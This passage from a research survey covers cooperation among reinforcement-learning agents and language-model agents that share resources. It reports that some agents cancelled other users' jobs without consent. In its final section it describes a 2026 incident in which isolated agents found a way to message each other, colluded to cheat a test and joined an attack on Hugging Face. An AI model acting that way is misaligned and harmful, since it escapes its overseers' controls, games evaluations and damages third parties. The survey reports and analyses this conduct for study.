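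Larger groups reach the limit at a smaller weight. If each of n agents gives weight a to the satisfaction of every other agent, the total satisfaction is the total reward divided by 1 − a(n − 1), so with five agents a must stay below one quarter. The simplest way to avoid the problem is for each agent to give weight only to the others' environmental rewards. A designer could create the loop by accident if agents exchanged their full training rewards, which already contain the terms for other agents.

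### Mixed altruists in Cleanup and Harvest

In most of the experiments with altruistic agents described so far, every altruist had the same preferences. McKee and colleagues trained populations of 30 agents and drew five at random for each episode, so an agent did not always have the same partners. Each agent had a target angle, which represented how it preferred to divide reward between itself and others. In uniform populations, all agents had the same angle. In mixed populations, the angles varied around an average, with a standard deviation of between about 6° and 11°. The table shows the mean collective return in Cleanup and in HarvestPatch, a version of Harvest in which apples grow in separate patches.

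| Population | HarvestPatch | Cleanup |
|---|---|---|
| all at 0° (selfish) | 588 | −10 |
| all at 45° | 666 | 1 |
| all at 90° (altruistic) | 1,553 | 564 |
| mixed, average 45° | 764 | 6 |
| mixed, average 60° | 861 | 319 |
| mixed, average 75° | 1,168 | 1,938 |

In Cleanup, the mixed population with an average of 75° had more than three times the return of the uniform altruists and divided the rewards much more evenly (an equality score of 0.87 against 0.41). In HarvestPatch, the uniform altruists had the higher return but divided the rewards less evenly than the mixed population (0.29 against 0.76).

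McKee and colleagues argue that diversity produces the benefit by helping a population avoid the split into a few eaters and many helpers that arises among uniform altruists. But the populations in this comparison also differed in average altruism, and none of the uniform populations had a target of 75°. An agent with that target meets it when others earn on average 3.7 times as much as it does, so unlike an agent with a target of 90°, it still has a reason to collect some apples. Milder altruism alone could therefore explain much of the result.

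The comparison at an equal average of 45° gives little evidence that diversity helps. In Cleanup, the two returns were 6 and 1, while a good population earned nearly 2,000. In HarvestPatch, the difference was about 100, well within the variation between mixed populations. A better test compares more varied populations with less varied ones that have the same average. In HarvestPatch, greater variety slightly raised the median agent's return when average altruism was high. Cleanup showed no significant effect of this kind.

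The agents' preferences did affect the roles they took. McKee and colleagues observed one successful mixed population in each game. In Cleanup, agents with higher target angles removed more waste, and they left for the river while apples were still available. In HarvestPatch, they more often spared the last apple in a patch and kept farther away from other agents, which prevented crowding. The more altruistic agents also tended to end up with a smaller share of the reward. This matched their preferences, but a designer who counts only environmental reward would see them as giving up reward for the other agents' benefit.

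### When agents can leave a partner

McKee and colleagues chose each group at random. If agents can instead leave a bad partner, cooperators can end up together, and defectors have fewer cooperators to exploit. Russell, Leung and Turrini (2026), in *The Dynamics of Policy Gradient in Social Dilemmas with Partner Selection*, worked out when being able to leave is enough to make independent learners cooperate. In their Prisoner's Dilemma, mutual cooperation gives each player B, mutual defection gives each c, a lone defector gets B + c and a lone cooperator gets 0. Defecting therefore always earns c more than cooperating in the current round.

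Consider an episode of two rounds under a rule called out-for-tat, which keeps a pair together only if both cooperated. Each agent cooperates with a fixed probability during the episode, so partners don't retaliate. Let y be the first partner's probability of cooperating, with mean μ and variance V across the population. An agent that defects gets a new partner, who cooperates with probability μ on average. An agent that cooperates keeps its partner with probability y, and its partner in the second round therefore cooperates with an average probability of

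average of [y·y + (1 − y)μ] = μ + V

By cooperating in the first round, the agent thus gains BV in the second, because a partner who has just cooperated is likely to be a more cooperative one. Cooperation costs c in each round, so learning favours it if

BV > 2c

If all agents are equally cooperative, V is zero and partner choice achieves nothing. V is largest, at one quarter, when half the population always cooperates and half always defects, and even then B must be more than eight times c. If half cooperate 90% of the time and half 10%, V is 0.16 and B must be more than 12.5 times c. Longer episodes lower the required ratio of B to c because a good partnership lasts longer.

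Russell and colleagues prove that the population ends up defecting if pairs always stay together or always separate, because an agent's action then has no effect on whom it plays next. The reverse of out-for-tat keeps a pair together only if both agents defected. Over two rounds, it gives the same benefit as out-for-tat because it leaves defectors with bad partners.

When the agents' behaviour varies enough at the start, the population becomes more cooperative, but never fully cooperative. Learning makes the agents more alike, so there is less to gain from keeping a good partner. Agents with different reward functions might maintain the variation, since they need not all learn the same behaviour, but they may also want different partners.

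### Choosing partners by different moral rewards

Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2024), in *Dynamics of Moral Behavior in Heterogeneous Populations of Learning Agents*, tested this with nine types of agent. In every episode, each of 16 agents saw what all the others had done in their last game, chose a partner, and played one round of the Prisoner's Dilemma. The game has the form just described, with B = 3 and c = 1. Selfish agents learned from their game reward. The researchers gave four other types a moral reward instead:

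| Type | Reward it learns from |
|---|---|
| Utilitarian | the sum of both players' game rewards |
| Deontological | −5 for defecting against a partner that cooperated in its last game, otherwise 0 |
| Equality | highest when both players earn the same |
| Kindness | 5 for cooperating, otherwise 0 |

The remaining four types were their opposites. Anti-utilitarian agents were rewarded for lowering the total, malicious deontological agents earned 5 for defecting against a partner that had cooperated on its last move, inequality agents were rewarded for unequal results, and aggressive agents earned 5 for defecting against anyone. Each population contained eight agents of one type and one of every other type.

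Cooperation reached about 70% in populations with a utilitarian or kind majority, and about 60% in those with a deontological majority. The deontological agents cooperated almost all the time but accumulated the lowest game reward of any type. They preferred anti-utilitarian and aggressive partners, who defected against them.

This follows from their reward function. A deontological agent loses reward only when it defects against a cooperator, so it can't lose any by choosing a defector. All agents acted at random 5% of the time, so even one that had learned always to cooperate would defect by accident in 2.5% of games. It would lose an average of 0.125 per game with a cooperative partner and nothing with a defector. To avoid this small loss, it chooses partners that exploit it and gives up the game reward of 3 that it would get from mutual cooperation, which its own reward function doesn't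 count.

Partner choice did not exclude defectors in the mixed populations. Anastassacos, Hailes and Musolesi had found earlier that it could lead a population of purely selfish agents to cooperate, because they all preferred cooperative partners and had to cooperate to attract them. In the mixed populations, some agents sought out defectors. Anti-utilitarian agents avoided the deontological majority, since reliable cooperators made it hard to keep the total payoff low. Malicious deontological agents earned their moral reward only by exploiting cooperators, so they avoided selfish agents, which were likely to defect. Most other types chose selfish agents about as often as they chose other agents, even though selfish agents often defected.

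Selfish agents learned mostly to defect in nearly every population. They cooperated most, about 40% of the time, when the majority cared about equality, even though the equality agents also cooperated only about 40% of the time. Equality agents are indifferent between mutual cooperation and mutual defection, so they never learned to cooperate fully. But they must match their partner's move to get an equal result, and they can see the partner's previous move. This may have made them behave somewhat like tit-for-tat players, which would give a selfish partner a reason to cooperate.

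Prosocial agents generally earned less in the game than selfish and antisocial ones. They stayed in the population only because Tennant and colleagues kept the number of each type fixed. If designers copied the agents with the highest game rewards, the deontological type would be the first to disappear, and the agents that exploit it would lose their best source of reward.

The populations described above had no penalty for exploitation. *Investigating the Impact of Direct Punishment on the Emergence of Cooperation* (2023) studies agents that can punish their partners and choose whom to partner with. With punishment alone, cooperation rose for a time and then gave way to free-riding. When agents could also choose partners, they came to prefer cooperators and agents that punished justly, and cooperation ended up higher than with punishment alone. Adding punishment by third parties slowed learning,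 probably because there was more to learn.

Ren, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Bottom-Up Reputation Promotes Cooperation with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, used reputation instead. Each agent plays with four neighbours, who then rate its behaviour. Its reputation P, between 0 and 1, is a running average of these ratings, and its training reward is

r [w + (1 − w)P]

where r is its environmental reward and w is the share that doesn't depend on reputation. The agents also learn how to rate. Much as LIO agents do with payments, they adjust their ratings according to how the neighbours' changed behaviour affects their own reward. This led to stable cooperation and to clusters of cooperators.

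Because each agent rates others in its own interest, neighbours can disagree about the same agent. Ren and colleagues found that this could help or hinder cooperation, depending on how strong the dilemma was. A drawback of the formula is that a bad reputation reduces an agent's losses when r is negative, as it can be for a cooperator surrounded by defectors. With w = 0.5, a loss of 1 counts as 1 for an agent with a perfect reputation and as 0.5 for one with the worst. An agent with w = 1 ignores its reputation, so ratings can't deter it unless its neighbours also use them to decide how to treat it.

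## Language-model agents that act for different users

Most of the agents described so far learned from numerical rewards. A language model that orders dinner or manages a researcher's computing jobs usually receives no such reward while it works. It has instructions from its user and dispositions from its training, and its parameters normally stay fixed during the task. To take account of what another agent gains, it has to rely on text, such as a message about what the other user wants, a queue that shows which requests went through, or a shared record of a success.

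Such text can serve the same purposes as rewards did for the foragers. An agent that sees another agent's request succeed has evidence about what would work for itself. An agent that knows what another user needs can concede something its own user cares less about, or predict what the other user's agent will do. But the users' goals aren't measured in a common unit, so the agent has to judge from the wording how much each goal matters.

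### Four researchers and one budget

*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) studies agents that work for different users but share a resource. In one scenario, four people have jobs on a computing cluster overnight, and each has an agent to manage them. Nadia's 40 jobs are evidence for a launch decision, and every missing one will raise a question. Viktor wants ten runs for a paper, though the later ones add less than the first few. Omar's 40 jobs are routine checks, and he tells his agent to drop as many as it needs to. Rosa has one large job in two stages and writes that "Friday is genuinely fine". Each job has a value for scoring that the agents never see. At the start, each agent has only its own user's message.

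The jobs need 288 million tokens (the units in which language models produce text), but the shared budget is 100 million. All the jobs start automatically and use about 320,000 tokens a minute in total. If no agent steps in, the budget runs out after a little over five hours, before any job finishes. Most jobs take 15 hours, and even the first stage of Rosa's takes seven and a half.

The users' interests conflict, because running all of Nadia's jobs leaves room for only five of Viktor's, and running all of Viktor's leaves room for only 25 of Nadia's. But either plan is better for both of them than doing nothing, and neither is worse for Omar and Rosa, who would get nothing anyway. The agents can avoid the worst outcome without caring about one another's users, as long as somebody cancels enough jobs early.

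### One agent per user or one coordinator

Paliskara and colleagues compared teams, in which each agent serves one user and can message the others, with a single coordinator that receives every user's request. They ran 77 scenarios in four environments:

- **Token budget:** 4 to 16 researchers share a cluster, as in the example.
- **Merge queue:** four programmers each want a software fix released before a deadline, but the shared test machines can't check all the fixes in time.
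- **Clinic:** urgent patients call a fully booked clinic. To fit one in, an agent has to move a routine appointment and rebook the displaced patient. A team has 17 to 52 agents, one per caller.
- **Personal assistant:** 4 to 16 people share a food order or a booking, and one of them makes a particular request.

In the first two environments, the score is the value of the completed work as a percentage of the best possible value. In the clinic, it is the percentage of urgent patients whom the agents book in time while rebooking anyone they displace. The clinic rows cover the harder scenarios, in which the facts about a patient arrive over several calls.

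| Environment | Model | Coordinator | Team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token budget | Claude Opus 5 | 64 | 30 |
| Token budget | Claude Sonnet 5 | 32 | 12 |
| Merge queue | Claude Opus 5 | 92 | 81 |
| Merge queue | Claude Sonnet 5 | 93 | 78 |
| Clinic | Claude Opus 5 | 85 | 70 |
| Clinic | Claude Sonnet 5 | 60 | 45 |
| Clinic | GPT-5.6 Sol | 93 | 57 |
| Clinic | GPT-5.6 Terra | 70 | 45 |
| Clinic | Qwen3.8-max | 76 | 68 |

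In the personal assistant environment, coordinators honoured the request about twice as often as teams did.

The researchers also tested teams whose agents could not message one another. When these teams shared a token budget, they reached only 7% of the optimum with Opus 5 and 2% with Sonnet 5. In the clinic, they did at least as well as teams with messages for every model except GPT-5.6 Terra, and Opus 5 did clearly better without messages (81% against 70%). Clinic agents could read a common calendar and one another's patient notes, so they could coordinate by observing outcomes.

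### Where the teams lost value

In the token-budget environment, agents were less likely to act in larger teams. The share that acted at least once fell from 66% in teams of 4 to 10% in teams of 16 for Sonnet 5 agents, and from 82% to 25% for GPT-5.6 Sol agents. Meanwhile, the jobs kept using tokens on work that would never finish.

Some agents instead cancelled or cut back other users' jobs without consent. GPT and Qwen agents did this about four to seven times per episode, Sonnet 5 agents about once every two episodes, and Opus 5 agents never. Episodes with such takeovers usually scored higher than other episodes of the same scenario because the takeovers freed part of the budget. The group score does not measure whether the jobs' owners consented.

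Teams in the merge queue paid little attention to the value of each fix. In pairs of fixes that a team released, the more valuable one went first only 19% to 49% of the time, compared with 50% for a random order. Coordinators put the more valuable fix first in 97% to 100% of pairs.

Missing information explains only some of the teams' failures in the clinic scenarios. When each patient gave all the facts in one call, the gap between GPT-5.6 Sol's coordinator and its team shrank from 36 percentage points to 4, so scattered information explains most of that gap. For Opus 5, the gap shrank only from 14 points to 12. Even in the scattered scenarios, the Opus 5 agent handling a patient had all the facts by its last action in 57% of the cases where the team failed. These agents often booked the patient on a later day instead of moving a routine appointment.

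Among the personal assistants, the request often arrived too late. In nearly every episode, somebody sent it to the agent that placed the order, but it had reached that agent's context (the text the model works from) by the time of the order in only 47% to 67% of episodes. The team honoured the request 56% to 68% of the time when it had arrived by then and 19% to 36% of the time when it had not.

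Some of these requests involved no conflict. In one scenario, Darius, who has coeliac disease, doesn't want the group to spend its budget on an expensive certified gluten-free meal for him, because two side dishes will do and leave more money for everyone else. An assistant that orders him the expensive meal anyway may mean well, like the red forager that leaves its partner a red berry. Depending on the model, 65% to 77% of team episodes included edits that went against a user's request, though Paliskara and colleagues did not establish that these edits caused the gap.

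### What helped

When the Claude teams shared a token budget, adding a lead agent with no jobs of its own raised their scores by 13 to 57 percentage points. A lead told to rank jobs strictly by value even beat the coordinator in groups of four and eight. The lead had an advantage in this comparison because it was told to put tokens where they would do the most good, while the coordinator was told only to do its best for everyone.

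In the hardest merge-queue scenario, having a lead without further guidance lowered the team's score from 65% to 38% with Opus 5 and from 55% to 44% with Sonnet 5. When the lead and all the agents knew the release manager's order of priority, and the lead immediately dropped the least important fix, both models averaged 97% across the three scenarios. Opus 5 agents did about as well with the priorities alone, so they had mainly lacked a common scale for comparing their users' goals.

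In the clinic, the most effective instructions for agents were to try every option for a same-day booking, act on information from other callers, and book before ending a call. The success rate rose from 70.5% to 95.3% with Opus 5 and from 65.3% to 91.8% with Sonnet 5. Both results were better than the coordinators', but the coordinators had not received these instructions.

For the personal assistants, the researchers changed the ordering software so that an agent couldn't check out with unread messages. When they reran episodes that had failed, teams honoured the request 73% of the time with Opus 5 and 62% with Sonnet 5, compared with 46% and 30% in reruns without any change, so the software change accounts for only part of the recovery.

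In the clinic and the personal assistant environment, these remedies changed nobody's goals and left each agent serving its own user, so much of the loss there must have come from poor coordination. The token-budget results are harder to interpret, because a lead that decides whose jobs to drop also settles a conflict of interest. Paliskara and colleagues designed all the scenarios to allow useful compromises, so the results provide little evidence about users whose goals are directly opposed.

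### When every agent sees the same success

Agents can underuse a shared resource even when they all have correct information and each would gain by acting differently. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) gave each of 16 agents one job to complete on server A or server B before a deadline. Server A had failed and then recovered, but the agents' status report was two rounds old and still listed it as down.

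The researchers first tested whether agents would discover that server A had recovered. In one controlled test, no Claude Haiku 5.5 or GPT-6 Luna agent tried server A unless its instructions described how the server might recover. Once there was a record of another agent's success there, every remaining Haiku agent chose A, even without the description. This is the simplest form of learning from others' outcomes, because the jobs were all alike and what had worked for one agent could work for another.

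But server A had limited room. In the final round of the main test, nine jobs remained, and A could complete six and B two. If m agents choose A and b choose B, the number of completed jobs is

min(m, 6) + min(b, 2)

Sending seven jobs to A and two to B completes eight. Sending all nine to A completes six, which is almost exactly what happened with Haiku, Luna, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite agents used both servers but favoured the smaller one, and completed 4.9 jobs on average.

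Selfishness doesn't explain the crowding, because if the other eight agents choose A, the ninth has a 6 in 9 chance of success there but is certain to succeed at B. The agents in this test did not know that nine jobs remained, but in a separate test with Haiku and Luna, the crowding persisted when the agents were told.

The way a language model chooses explains this result. Given a prompt, it assigns a probability to each possible answer and draws one. The nine agents had identical prompts and could not see one another's choices, so each chose A with the same probability p. Even at the best value of p, about 0.74, the group completes only 7.4 jobs on average, because too many agents sometimes choose the same server by chance. With p = 1, the group completes six. Ezaki and colleagues estimated these probabilities from some groups and used them to predict the results of others. Across the conditions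 in which choices varied at all, the average error was 0.056 jobs.

Better reasoning doesn't necessarily prevent crowding. If an agent works out that A will be crowded and switches to B, its copies may do the same, as the fast-learning drivers did when they abandoned a busy road together. In earlier experiments by the same researchers, a warning that other drivers might follow the same advice led agents to change routes together, and the congestion persisted.

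Ezaki and colleagues therefore gave the agents different inputs. They added a number between 0 and 1 to each prompt, without saying what it was for. In one version all nine agents in a group had the same number, and in the other each had its own. Across all groups, the two versions used the same prompts and differed only in how the prompts were grouped. The table shows the mean number of jobs completed.

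| Model | No number | Same number for the group | Different numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 6.00 | 5.12 | 7.25 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 5.04 | 5.50 | 7.25 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 6.00 | 6.00 | 6.17 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 6.00 | 6.00 | 6.00 |

Sol chose A in 160 of 216 decisions when groups shared a number and in 158 when they did not, but which agents chose it changed. In another test, Sol agents never chose B when their number was below 0.7 but chose it two thirds of the time when it was higher. A shared number could therefore move a whole group to B, the smaller server, while different numbers could split the group between the two servers.

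Haiku agents ignored the numbers unless they were given an explicit rule, which assigned numbers below 0.22 to B and all others to A. With that rule, they completed 7.46 jobs. Opus 5.5 refused a third of the requests that contained a number, so its result shows little about how it would divide the work. To reach eight jobs reliably, the agents would need assigned roles or another round to correct a bad split.

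Sharing evidence can reduce the number of jobs a group completes. When A could complete only three jobs, the success record led more Luna agents to choose A, and completions fell from 4.71 to 3.75. When only six jobs remained, all of them could go to A without loss.

### Training a model on the other player's payoff

A designer can train a language model to take other agents' payoffs into account by including those payoffs in its reward. Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2024), in *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, did this by using reinforcement learning to train Gemma 2, a small open model with two billion parameters, on the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. One version received the sum of both players' payoffs, which is equivalent to a prosocial weight of one half. Another lost reward for defecting against a player that had just cooperated.

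At that weight, cooperating is better even against an agent that always defects, so a model that learns this reward perfectly is easy to exploit. *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (2025) notes the same danger in earlier research on moral constraints for language models.

Tennant and colleagues found that moral rewards could make the model unlearn a selfish strategy, and that some of the strategies it learned carried over to other matrix games. But the tasks that users delegate are far more complex than matrix games. A model that manages a user's calendar or a shared budget has to recognise social dilemmas without being given the other side's payoffs.

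*Pedagogical Games* provides better evidence on this point. After training only on numerical games with several players and no moral language, a model took up to 35% fewer harmful actions in unrelated interactive environments. The harmful actions decreased after training on repeated public goods games, in which players contribute to a fund that benefits everyone, but not after training on two-player games of reciprocity, possibly because a model can succeed with a single partner by copying its last move, a strategy that is of little use when several others are affected. The complexity of the games also had to suit the model's ability.

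Another approach doesn't use the other player's payoff. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, on choices calculated from economic theories of preference. One of these, *homo moralis*, gives some weight to the payoff the player would get if the other player acted in the same way. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, that payoff is 3 for cooperating and 1 for defecting. The calculation needs only the player's own payoffs, so it doesn't require a common unit, but it is best suited to games where the players have similar roles. In Emergency Merge, the cars and the ambulance have different roles, so considering what would happen if everybody acted like the ambulance doesn't much help the cars choose an action.

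Trained dispositions also don't guarantee good results for a group. In Harvest, for example, the eight language models exhausted the orchard. Paliskara and colleagues point out that most tests of cooperation among language models, such as GovSim and CoopEval, measure payoffs in a game rather than what a user gets.

### Agents that gave up their own task

Some language-model agents have accepted losses for other agents without their users telling them to. METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, examined a July 2026 incident at OpenAI in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). OpenAI had meant to keep about 1,200 agents isolated during a cybersecurity test, but they found a way to exchange messages. They worked together to cheat on the test, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

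Some agents volunteered for experiments that were likely to ruin their own task but would give the others information about the scoring. Other agents recruited them, sometimes pressing them hard. One agent with a large budget left hesitated to end its run, then agreed, reasoning: "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." Another dropped a risky experiment because the likely benefit did not justify the danger to its own task. METR did not notice agents free-riding on the others' work.

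The agents often wrote about helping peers in their reasoning, but their sacrifices are weak evidence of how much weight they gave to others' success. Many volunteers believed that their task was impossible or that they had already disqualified themselves. If an agent expects to lose 0.01 of a success and to bring the others one success in total, a weight of 1% on others' success is enough to justify the sacrifice. An agent that gave in to pressure might have given others' success no weight. The agents' concern for each other also did not extend to Hugging Face, which the attack harmed.

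Sociologist Or Rubin of Tel Aviv University offers three hypotheses in i24NEWS's *AI Agents Are Learning To Work Together* (2026). The agents may have been too agreeable to resist repeated requests, they may have picked up patterns of self-sacrifice from human writing, or their training may have rewarded group success. To test these hypotheses against each other, researchers would have to vary the pressure on an agent, what it stands to lose, and who benefits. Villin and Dimitrakakis similarly changed an agent's partners to distinguish altruism from a preference for the helpful act itself. METR could not run such tests on the unreleased model that was mainly involved because it could not query the model.
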